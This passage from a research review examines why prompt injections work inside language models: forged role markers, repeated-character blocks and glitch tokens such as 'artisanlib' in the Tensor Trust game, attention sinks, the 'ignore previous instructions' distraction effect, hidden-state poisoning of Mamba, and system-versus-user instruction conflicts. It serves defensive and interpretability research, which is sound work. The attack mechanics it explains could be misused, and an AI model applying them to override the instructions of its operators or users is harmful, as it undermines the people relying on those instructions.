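Rotation made most kinds of injection less successful but did not stop them, and it made no difference on RuLES. On StruQ-ID, the attack success rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. On average, the added vector improved results little or not at all. These benchmarks mix several kinds of attack, so the averages do not show how much of the fall comes from forged markers.

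Zverev and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With ordinary embeddings, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With the added vector, they were perfect in the early layers, but their accuracy fell in later layers to about the level of the ordinary model. With rotation, they were perfect at the start and stayed the most accurate throughout, possibly because a model can cancel an added vector by subtracting the same vector from every data token, while a rotation changes each word's embedding differently and is harder to undo.

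If the added signal fades, renewing it at later layers might help. In a preliminary experiment on Llama 3, researchers added a role vector to the residual stream at almost every layer and fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples, including many-shot jailbreaks that the model should resist. This slowed the model's learning from harmful examples more than the same fine-tuning without role vectors did, and more than adding the vectors only to the embeddings. But the model also learned more slowly from examples in a harmless number-sequence task, so some of the protection may have come from weaker in-context learning in general rather than better recognition of who was speaking.

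Zverev and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents "this is an instruction". They planted an unrelated instruction in the data of 1,000 prompts and measured what share of its tokens activated this direction. In the ordinary model, 39% of the planted tokens did, compared with 12% of all data tokens. With rotation, the figures were 15% and 5%. The method itself may explain part of this drop. For the rotated model, the researchers found the direction by comparing normal instructions with rotated data, so it may partly detect the rotation. A planted instruction, which is also rotated, would then score low even if the model represented it as an instruction.

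Their last experiment is better evidence of cause. They ran the rotated model on the same 1,000 prompts but gave the tokens of the planted instruction their ordinary, unrotated embeddings. The words, their order and the delimiters stayed the same, but the model followed the planted instruction almost twice as often. The rotated embeddings therefore did protect this model. It is unclear whether the unrotated tokens worked because the model treated them as instructions or because they stood out from the rotated text around them. Rotating these tokens by a different angle would help separate the two explanations, because they would still stand out but would no longer have the embeddings of instructions.

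## Repeated characters and rare tokens

Two other strategies from Tensor Trust look like nonsense, unlike a forged role marker, which resembles something the model has seen in training. One is to open an attack with a long block of repeated characters, and the other is to include the rare token artisanlib. Neither gives the model a reason to comply, so persuasion can't explain why they worked.

Toyer and colleagues report that players used blocks of repeated characters to make the model treat the opening defence as unrelated text. Players had tried paragraphs of random text before settling on repetition. The rare token "artisanlib" often made GPT-3.5 Turbo ignore the instructions before or after the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine that model's activations, but researchers have studied repetition and rare tokens inside open models.

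### How the first token becomes a sink

A head's attention weights always add up to 1. For the token at position i, the weight on token j is

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)),

where s is the head's score for a pair of tokens and the sum runs over all tokens up to i. Even a head with nothing relevant to attend to has to put its weight somewhere. It usually goes to the first token, which often carries no information because many models insert a special start token there. A token that attracts weight in this way is an attention sink. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

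The model can identify the first token because that token has no earlier ones to attend to. It therefore gives itself a weight of 1, and its attention output contains only its own information. Every later token gets a mixture. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate how mixing changes the length of the output. If the vectors being mixed have length 1 and any two of them have an average cosine of c, the expected squared length is

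c + (1 − c) Σⱼ aⱼ².

For the first token the sum is 1, so the length is 1. If c is 0.3 and a later token spreads its weight evenly over 64 tokens, the squared length is 0.3 + 0.7/64, or 0.31, and the length is about 0.56. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 about 64 tokens later. The MLPs in the first two layers amplify this difference until the first token's activation is very long and points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. Heads in later layers then give it high scores.

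Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested what causes sinks by forcing the sixteenth token of a text to attend only to itself. The share of heads that used this token as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the first token's position number had little effect on its role as a sink. So an attention output that isn't mixed with other tokens helps to create a sink, more strongly in some models than in others.

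### Why a long run looks like a beginning

Averaging copies of the same vector gives that vector, so in a text made of one repeated token, every position has the same unmixed output as the first. Kiya and colleagues found extreme activations at all positions of such texts in Llama 3.2 3B. When they put one different token near the start, the activations after it returned to normal.

That test used texts of only 64 tokens. In the game, the block came after the defender's instructions, so it would have had to be long enough to outweigh them. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, proved that a long enough run always does this. As the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of the same token alone. For one layer, the remaining difference is at most

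2rk exp(δ) / n,

where n is the number of copies, k is the number of tokens before them, r is the length of the longest vector being mixed, and δ limits how unevenly the head can spread its attention. Suppose 20 tokens come before the run and a head gives each of them ten times the weight of a copy. With 200 copies, the earlier tokens still get half the weight. With 1,800 copies, they get a tenth.

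Yona and colleagues then looked for the components involved, mainly in LLaMA-2 7B. Heads in its first layer give low scores to a token's own copies, so they attend to other tokens if they can. The first token has no others to attend to, and in a long run of one repeated token, nearly all the others are copies. One neuron (a single unit of an MLP) in the first layer perfectly separated first tokens from later ones. Two "sink neurons" in the next layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the activation, and they respond to long runs in the same way.

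It took about 450 copies to create a sink in LLaMA-1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words never created one in LLaMA-2, however often the researchers repeated them. All four models had sink neurons, but the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA-2.

### Switching off the false sinks

When Yona and colleagues set the sink neurons' output to zero, the extreme activations shrank at both the first token and the repeated tokens. But a model needs the sink at the first token to write fluently, so they also designed a narrower repair. It leaves the first token alone and, at every later token, sets the sink neuron to its value at the second token, where there is normally no sink.

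The repair had little effect on ordinary tasks. Across five benchmarks and three models, 13 of the 15 scores changed by less than one percentage point, although Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five. Yona and colleagues report that the repair also stopped models from drifting into unrelated text when told to repeat a word, but they give examples rather than a success rate. The evidence that these neurons cause the extreme activations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause the strange output.

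Drifting into unrelated text is a different failure from obeying an attacker. Earlier researchers had used repetition to make ChatGPT reveal memorised training data, and Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how attention sinks would lead a model to reveal such data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that asking a model to repeat a token was an unreliable way to make it diverge.

### Could false sinks explain the game's attacks?

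False sinks could weaken a defence by taking attention away from it. Suppose one attention head gives a score of 7 to the defender's rule and 5 to the first token as the model begins its reply. If we ignore all other tokens, the rule gets exp(7) / (exp(7) + exp(5)), or 88% of the weight. If the attacker adds 400 copies of a token and each becomes a sink with a score of 5, the rule's share falls below 2%.

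The runs may be too short for this explanation. The game limited attacks to 500 tokens, and three of the four models needed at least 1,000 copies. But the threshold varies widely between models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's might have been low. In one example, Pythia-12b produced unrelated text after 50 copies of a short word. In LLaMA-2, two different words were enough to produce extreme activations at the start of a text if the same first-layer head handled both.

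Short runs can also worsen a model's predictions without creating new sinks. Peng and colleagues repeated the first word of ordinary texts and measured how well Llama 3.2 1B predicted the rest. With eight copies, the average loss (the negative natural log of the probability given to the correct next token) rose from 3.32 to 3.66, which means the typical probability fell by about 29%.

A simpler possibility is that the model treats the block as a kind of delimiter. Web pages often separate sections with a line of repeated characters, so the model may have learned that a new text begins after such a line. If so, a single line should work about as well as a long block, whereas false sinks should appear only above some length.

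A researcher could compare the two accounts on an open model on which these attacks still work. They would keep the command fixed, vary the length of the run, and record the sink neurons' activity and the attack success rate. A second set of attacks would replace the run with varied filler of the same length, since moving the command further from the system prompt can also change the model's response to it. They would then apply Yona and colleagues' repair and, in a separate test, make the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. If only the repair made the attacks fail, false sinks would be the cause in that model.

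### Tokens that training missed

Rare tokens exist because developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string common in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token even if it hardly appears in the training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one document that repeated a nonsense variable name. Other rare tokens are fragments left over from merging, such as "TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, which the tokenizer usually merges further into the username "TheNitromeFan".

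Most models have an input embedding for each token, which enters the first layer, and a separate output embedding, which they use to choose the next token. Training adjusts an input embedding only when its token appears in the text, but many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. If each step shrinks an unused token's input embedding by 0.003%, 100,000 steps leave it with about 5% of its original length. The output embeddings of unused tokens change at every step because training keeps lowering the probability of those tokens, which pushes their output embeddings in a similar direction.

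Land and Bartolo used both effects to find under-trained tokens. They looked for very short input embeddings or, in models that use the same embeddings for input and output, for output embeddings close to the average of known unused tokens. They then took the 2% of the vocabulary with the most suspicious scores and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. For OLMo, a model with public training data, the scores closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Checking only the top 2% confirmed 175 tokens, compared with 191 for the whole vocabulary.

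The confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. They were more common in models that used another model's vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Adapted from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

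Such a token could disturb a model because its embedding is close to zero. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, which would enlarge what remains of the embedding's random starting values and pass mostly that to the first layer. *GlitchProber* (2024) detected these tokens from unusual attention scores and MLP activity in the middle layers, so the disturbance does spread beyond the embedding. But even if a model cannot repeat a token, that token does not necessarily make the model ignore the sentence next to it.

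### The case of artisanlib

The evidence on artisanlib itself is behavioural. Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, asked ChatGPT to repeat long lists of tokens and followed up on the ones it left out. The tokens it had difficulty repeating included artisanlib, number 81,259 in the vocabulary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share. ChatGPT's replies to such tokens were often blank or cut short, and Fell suggested that it was producing a token that marks the beginning or end of a text.

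If artisanlib also resembled such a marker when the model read it, it would act as a hidden boundary between the defence and the attack. This is speculative, because a model can fail to produce a token for reasons unrelated to how it reads that token. Toyer and colleagues also suspected that GPT-4 was more resistant to the artisanlib attack, although it has the same vocabulary.

A better test would change the tokens without changing the text. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this to repair faulty tokens in ten open models. For each faulty token, they searched for a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells exactly the same string and used it instead. This repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average. They also inserted faulty tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of these requests with the original tokens and 6.1% with the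 replacements. The characters were identical, so the difference must have come from how the text was split into tokens.

But Tang and colleagues counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary was faulty, far above Land and Bartolo's figures. Many of these tokens were therefore probably not under-trained. The requests were also jailbreaks, whereas players used artisanlib to override a defender's instructions.

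Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 extended the GPT-3.5 vocabulary, so artisanlib is probably a single token in them too. A researcher could check whether its embedding is unusually short and whether adding it makes the game's attacks more successful. If so, they could spell it with ordinary tokens and see whether the advantage disappears. To find out whether lack of training is the cause, they could train only that token's embedding on sentences that contain it. If the attacks stopped working, under-training would explain them in that model. Only OpenAI could run the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

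### Do the effects persist?

Some newer models are designed to rely less on a first-token sink. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned extra option that competes with the tokens for attention. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards any weight placed on this option, so a head can attend to nothing. Other models gate each head's output, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) says removes the reason for a sink. In a test reported by AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, gpt-oss-20b resisted 254 of 256 attempts to make it leak data through repetition. The test did not cover repeated characters placed before an injected command.

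OpenAI replaced the vocabulary containing artisanlib when it released GPT-4o, so artisanlib may no longer be a single token. But Land and Bartolo found other under-trained tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, including phrases from Chinese lottery advertisements. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes an extended version of that vocabulary, with 201,088 tokens. Tang and colleagues also found faulty tokens in recent open models, including 11.9% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B. They cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as well, but that report describes Claude Opus 5 inventing the rest of an unfinished prompt made of ordinary words.

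## "Ignore previous instructions" and the shift of attention

The best-known prompt injection tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and follow a new one. One guess is that the model's attention heads shift from the old instructions to the new one as it begins its reply. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) looked for this shift in five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

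They gave each model an instruction followed by some data, and measured attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its reply. For each head, they added up the weights on the instruction's tokens:

Attn(I) = Σᵢ α(i),

where α(i) is the weight on token i and the sum runs over the instruction I. With harmless data, some heads in Llama 3 8B gave the instruction a large share of their weight. When the data contained an injected command, much of that weight moved to the command. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

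The effect isn't limited to attacks that tell the model to ignore something. The experiments also included a bare command, a command after special characters such as line breaks, and a command after a fake answer to the original task. The more often a type of attack succeeded, the less total attention the original instruction received. But this compares averages for a few types of attack, so it doesn't show that attention predicts which individual attacks succeed.

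### Choosing the heads and computing the score

Most heads barely react to an injection, so Hung and colleagues needed a rule for finding the ones that do. They had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple order to ignore the instruction added at the end. For each head, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of Attn(I) over the normal sentences (N) and the attacks (A). They kept the head if

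(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0.

They set k to 4, so the two groups' means could not meet or cross even after each moved four standard deviations towards the other. The table applies the rule to three invented heads.

| Head | Normal: mean, deviation | Attack: mean, deviation | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.04 | 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12 | Yes |
| B | 0.50, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.18 − 0.40 = −0.22 | No |
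| C | 0.30, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04 | Yes |

Head B's average falls further than head C's, but it varies too much from one text to the next.

The focus score of a new input is the average of Attn(I) over the heads that were kept. Suppose that on the trail page, head A gives 25% of its weight to the request for a summary and head C gives 13%, so the focus score is (0.25 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.19. These two heads average 0.45 on normal text and 0.15 on attacks, so a threshold of 0.30 would flag the page.

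In Llama 3 8B, the rule kept 0.3% of the heads, or about three. On deepset, a public collection of injections, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads. A stricter rule that left about one head scored 0.869. Across the five models, AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and 0.99 or 1.00 on a second benchmark. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier that Meta trained on injections, scored 0.75 on deepset and 0.97 on the second benchmark. The attention method's results were strong for 2024, given that it needed only 30 sentences and one crude attack.

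An attention head's weights add up to 1, so any extra text could take some weight from the instruction. Hung and colleagues found that longer harmless data lowered the score only slightly.

### Attention also shifts when attacks fail

The focus score detects injections well, but it doesn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B, which had to classify the sentiment of a text. With the weakest of six instruction templates, the model resisted 322 attacks, but Attention Tracker flagged all 322. With the two strongest templates, the model resisted all 500, and Attention Tracker still flagged them all.

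Qin and colleagues then trained two probes on the attention of every head. For each head they used the ratio

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data),

where S_ins is the weight on the instruction and S_data the weight on the data. This leaves out role tags and the start token, which often acts as a sink. The first probe learned to tell attacks from clean inputs and needed only about 10 heads per task in Qwen3-8B. The second learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones, and it usually needed 100 to 300. The two probes relied on largely different heads.

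With the weakest template, rejecting only inputs that both probes flagged let 1.6% of the 500 attacks succeed and wrongly rejected 12.4% of those the model would have resisted. So attention carries information about whether an attack succeeds, but in different heads from those that reveal an injection. However, the second probe may partly be detecting the type of attack.

A more basic objection to explanations based on attention is that a head's output also depends on the vectors it takes from the tokens, not just on the attention weights. The output is Σⱼ a(j)v(j), where a(j) is the weight on token j and v(j) is the vector taken from that token. If a head puts 70% of its weight on a token whose vector has length 0.1, that token contributes a vector of length 0.07 to the output. A token with 10% of the weight and a vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.3.

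In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers implanted a wrong name by changing a model's activations. The heads that copy names into the answer still attended to the correct name in the prompt at least as strongly as before, but they wrote the implanted name. Anyone looking only at the attention weights would have concluded that these heads were working normally.

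*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) raises a similar problem for jailbreaks. Text wrapped around a harmful request drew attention to itself, but by the same amount whether or not the model complied. Biasing attention in the heads that mattered had weak and inconsistent effects. But removing the whole output of selected heads reduced compliance and mostly left harmless behaviour unchanged.

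### Blocking and biasing attention

To answer these objections, researchers have to change the attention and see whether behaviour changes with it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *IterInject*, using Qwen3.5-27B and 90 attack cases from AgentDojo, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. In layers 31 to 47, the last token attended more to the injected text in the successful cases than in the failed ones, with most of the difference in a handful of heads.

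The researchers then blocked that attention by adding minus infinity to a head's scores for the injected text before the head turned them into weights, which made those weights zero. They kept the block in place while the model wrote up to 512 tokens, and counted a successful attack as reversed if the agent no longer made the malicious tool call.

| Layers with the block | Successful attacks reversed |
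|---|---|
| 31 to 47 (five layers) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| 3 to 27 (seven layers) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| 51 to 63 (four layers) | 3 of 28 (11%) |

The early block covered more layers but reversed fewer attacks, so the number of blocked layers can't explain the difference. But the sample is small. If all four early-layer reversals were among the nine, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06, and any other overlap would give a higher value. The evidence that blocking attention matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that layers 31 to 47 are special.

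Chen and colleagues also weakened or strengthened the attention in the same five layers, rather than removing it completely. Adding a bias b to the injected text's scores multiplies that text's weight by eᵇ, before the head rescales its weights to add up to 1. If a head gives the injected text 20% of its weight, a bias of −1 lowers that to about 8% and a bias of +1 raises it to about 40%.

| Size of the bias | Successes reversed by lowering attention | Failures reversed by raising attention |
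|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| 2 | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 32 (22%) |
| 5 | 6 of 28 (21%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| 10 | 10 of 28 (36%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |

The right-hand column is the stronger evidence, because damage alone is unlikely to make an agent issue the exact call the attacker wanted. A bias of +10 would give the injected text over 99.9% of the weight in the example, which no ordinary prompt is likely to do. The five reversals at +1 are therefore better evidence about normal operation than the 15 at +10. A useful control would add the same bias to harmless text in the tool result and check that the malicious calls do not appear.

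Studies of individual attention heads suggest the same thing. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, studied prompts that combine questions from several users, one of whom adds an instruction to change everyone's answers. They used activation patching in Llama 3.2 3B and found a few heads that affected whether the attack worked. These heads attended mostly to the injected instruction. They ran the analysis on only a small set of examples.

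Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, followed the process in more detail. In one of their tasks, a model chose the best of four web documents. In the attacked version, one document contained an instruction to favour a particular source. When they patched in each attention head's output from the clean run, one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 did by far the most to restore the original choice.

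That head copies whichever option it attends to. Each option's tokens already carry a code for that option, and the head passes the code on almost unchanged, with a cosine above 0.99. Persuasive words act through heads in earlier layers, which alter a feature of the option tokens, and this feature determines which option the copying head attends to. For such a head, the attention weights do show what information it uses. But choosing one of four letters is simpler than making a tool call, which an agent writes over many tokens.

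### Why most attacks survived the block

The block in layers 31 to 47 left 19 of the 28 attacks working. Even if each of the three blocks had reversed different attacks, 12 would have survived all three. If the model's reply depends on the injected command, information about the command must have reached the reply by another route.

Even with the strongest block in place, the injected text could still reach the model by several routes. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and only every fourth one uses ordinary attention. The block covered five of those 16 layers, and the other 11 could still attend to the injected text. The remaining 48 layers use linear attention, which carries earlier text forward in a running memory. These layers have no separate weight on each earlier token that a researcher could set to zero.

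The researchers also blocked only the last token's attention to the injected text. Tokens between that text and the reply, such as the rest of the tool result and the tags that open the assistant's turn, could still attend to the command and carry its content forward. On the trail page, tokens in a sentence after the hotel line could attend to the Alder in an early layer, and the last token could then get that information from them. Likewise, if the model begins its reply by restating the command, later tokens can attend to the restatement.

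Some routes may matter only when others are blocked, like the backup heads found in patching studies. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could prevent the last token from attending to the injected text in all 16 ordinary attention layers, then do the same for every token after the injected text. If the second block stopped many more attacks than the first, the tokens in between were passing the command on. Any attacks that survived both blocks would point to the running memory.

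Chen and colleagues also swapped the last token's activations between two versions of each injected text, which changed the agent's behaviour in only one or two of 28 cases. They conclude that the versions differ in how they redirect attention, not in how the model represents them. The result is weak evidence for this, because the injected text was still in the prompt after the swap and the tokens the model generated next could still attend to it.

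### Gates that each head learns

In October 2026, *Heads of Security* turned control of attention into a defence. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Every head then learns a gate for each pair of labels, which controls how much attention tokens with one label can pay to tokens with another. The gated weights are

a = softmax(s + log σ(g)),

where s is the head's usual scores, g is the gate's learned value and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. The softmax is the usual conversion of scores into weights. A gate near 0 almost hides the untrusted text from that head, while other heads can still read it.

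Training adjusted only the gates (46,080 numbers for Llama 3.3 70B) and left the original model unchanged. Each training example paired a reply that followed the user with one that followed an injected command, and taught the model to prefer the first. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 36.2% to 52.4%. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the gates also stopped most attacks, but task completion when there was no attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

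The researchers also tested gpt-oss-20b against language models trained to write attacks for a particular target. The best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the ordinary model, 85% against one fine-tuned to resist injections and 10% against the one with gates. An automated search with full access to the model's internals needed about three times as much computation to break half of the cases when the model had gates.

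To test whether each head needs its own gate, the researchers also reduced attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head and layer of gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the results on AgentDojo.

| Weight on untrusted text, before rescaling | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% of normal | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 9% of normal | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 4% of normal | 22.6% | Below 0.4% |
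| Set by learned gates | 59.6% | 1.1% |

Strong uniform suppression nearly eliminates the attacks, but an agent that can barely read its tool results also has trouble carrying out an attacker's task. The learned gates are better evidence because the agent still did its job. They show that controlling attention is enough to stop most of these attacks, though the attacks may not have worked by shifting attention. A defence can block something an attack needs without reversing what the attack changed.

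Most gates reduced their heads' attention to untrusted text, but a minority increased it. The researchers suspected that this minority helps the model notice injections, and tested the idea on gpt-oss-20b with emails from LLMail-Inject. The ordinary model flagged 11% of the injections. It flagged 28% with only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, 4% with only the gates that reduce it, and 3% with all the gates on. Reducing attention to an injected command protects the model from it, but also seems to make the model less likely to report it.

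The gates also changed the readings of the role probes that Ye and colleagues designed. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes identified tool results more accurately, and injected commands had lower Userness. So the role and attention explanations may describe parts of the same process. A token's activation can register a role tag only if attention brings information from the tag to the token, and the role the model registers may affect which heads attend to that token later.

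### Models with no attention to shift

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads. They read one token at a time and keep a hidden state, a fixed-size memory of everything so far. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, write the update as

h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + B(t)x(t).

h(t) is the hidden state after token t, and x(t) is the new input. A(t) determines how much of the old state is kept, B(t) determines how much of the input is added, and both depend on the current token. If six ordinary tokens each keep 99% of the old state, 94% remains at the end. If six unusual tokens each keep 30%, less than 0.1% remains. A model with attention could still attend to the earlier text, but Mamba has only its hidden state, so it cannot recover what those tokens erase.

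Le Mercier and colleagues first tested this by searching for six-token strings that would overwrite the state in Mamba's first block (its equivalent of a layer). After the best string, the state was almost the same whether or not other text had come before the string, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

They then tested seven readable phrases, including fake answers and orders to forget. Mamba-2.8b read a scientific abstract, then one of the phrases, then six more abstracts, and answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Its accuracy fell from about 62% without a phrase to an average of about 55% with one (guessing gives 50%). Five of the seven phrases had a statistically significant effect. Pythia-2.8b, an attention model of the same size trained on the same data, did not get worse on average, but its accuracy was close to chance even without the phrases. SmolLM3-3B, a stronger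 attention model, answered almost perfectly with or without them.

In a larger set of phrases, a fake status message stating that the text had been deleted lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. A message stating that the text had been kept permanently lowered it by 5.4 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the form of the message, which resembles the end of a task, and not from any mention of forgetting.

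Overwriting the first block does not fully explain the effect either. Most strings that an automated search optimised to overwrite it did less damage than the readable phrases. Accuracy was lower when a phrase produced larger outputs in blocks 28 to 37, and in block 29 the correlation was −0.97. Strings optimised to enlarge block 29's output were also effective, but they may change many other things too. Rescaling that output while keeping the text fixed would be a direct test. A follow-up paper, *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), used block outputs to detect these phrases in CVs. The detector worked well even on phrases built differently from those it was trained on, but this does not show which part of the signal causes the forgetting.

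Many newer models combine the two designs. In Jamba, seven-eighths of the layers are Mamba layers and the rest use attention. The seven phrases hardly affected its answers about the abstracts, presumably because its attention layers could recover what the Mamba layers had lost. But a combination of special characters, a fake answer and an order to ignore earlier text raised the success rate of prompt injections on Jamba from 49% to 74%. The same combination raised the rate from 40% to 51% on Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it from 27% to 17% on Llama 3.3 70B.

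Le Mercier and colleagues attribute Jamba's larger rise to its hidden state, but their results for the separate parts of the attack make this doubtful. A fake answer alone multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such state. Llama did better against the combined attack because the order to ignore earlier text made it more resistant. That order alone cut the success rate on Llama from 27% to 14%. The two models may therefore differ mainly in how they react to a familiar attack phrase, which depends on training as well as architecture. A researcher could test the role of the hidden state by saving Jamba's state just before the fake answer, restoring it just after, and checking whether the injection still succeeds as often.

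## Conflicts between system and user instructions

An order to ignore earlier instructions contains a familiar attack phrase and also contradicts those instructions. To study the contradiction on its own, researchers leave out the attack phrase and give a model two harmless, conflicting instructions. They might put an instruction to answer in English in the system message and one to answer in French in the user message. A short program can then check which instruction the model followed.

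### Training models to follow a ranking

OpenAI's rules already rank messages by role, but a model has to learn to apply the ranking. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to teach it. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a car-sales assistant should answer in Spanish if the user asks, but it should not become a gardening assistant even if the user asks.

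"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) trains a model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. The compatible examples split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different messages, and the model learns to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflict, the model learns to reply as if the lower-ranking one did not exist. For example, if the system message asks for a translation and the user's text contains an order to print something else, the model should translate that order.

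Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attack types left out of the training, including jailbreaks. They took this as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. But they measured only behaviour, and Wang and colleagues later found that models trained to separate roles can learn shortcuts instead.

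*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) refines the earlier ranking by placing conversation history between the user and the tools. It treats indirect prompt injection as one way the hierarchy can fail.

### How often the system message wins

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models from 2024 without attacking them. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules about language, capital letters, length and keywords. They tested each pair both ways, with one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, which made 1,200 prompts. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time, but when two rules conflicted, they followed the one in the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of replies on average.

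All six models also favoured lower case over capitals, and replies of more than ten sentences over short ones. A model that always wrote in lower case would follow the system instruction in half of the capitalisation prompts without distinguishing between roles, so it is essential to test each instruction in both roles.

The models followed the system's rule more often when the prompt stated which rule had priority. Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules as constraints 1 and 2 and added a sentence to the user message about which to follow. Obedience to the system's rule rose from 6.8% to 52.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.2% to 79.7% in Llama-3.1-70B. So these models can often apply a priority that is stated explicitly, but the role tags alone rarely led them to put the system's rule first.

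### Three patterns in eight models

Newer models differ more from one another. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 41 pairs of contradictory rules, with 50 tasks and five wordings for each side. Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, models followed the system instruction between 10% and 96% of the time.

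A model might obey the system message only because it comes first. To allow for this, the researchers also put both rules in a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first one. They then calculated

system advantage = (obedience to a rule in the system message) − (obedience to the same rule placed first in a user message).

If a model follows a rule 60% of the time when the rule is in the system message and 40% of the time when it is at the start of a user message, the model's system advantage is 20 percentage points.

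| Pattern | Model | System advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the system role | Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Little effect | Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Obeys the system role less | Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | −26 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −29 |

Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure because its chat format has no separate system role and adds the system text to the user's message. Its advantage should therefore be close to zero, and it is.

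In an earlier result, Ye and colleagues' probe hardly registered a correctly tagged system prompt in gpt-oss-20b when the prompt came 100 tokens into a conversation. But a system message in its usual place clearly influences this model more than the same words at the start of a user message. Either the tag works better in that position or the model uses information that the probe misses.

The negative values do not prove that a model ranks users above operators. Moving a rule into the system message also separates it from the task, and a model may be more likely to follow a rule that is next to the task, whatever the rule's role.

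The patterns also predicted how the models reacted to an attack phrase. When the user's rule came after an order to ignore all previous instructions, both Llama models obeyed the system message at most 2% of the time. None of the three models that favour the system role showed a similarly sharp drop in obedience. A system message that claimed absolute priority raised obedience by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b but made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

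### Reading the winner before the reply

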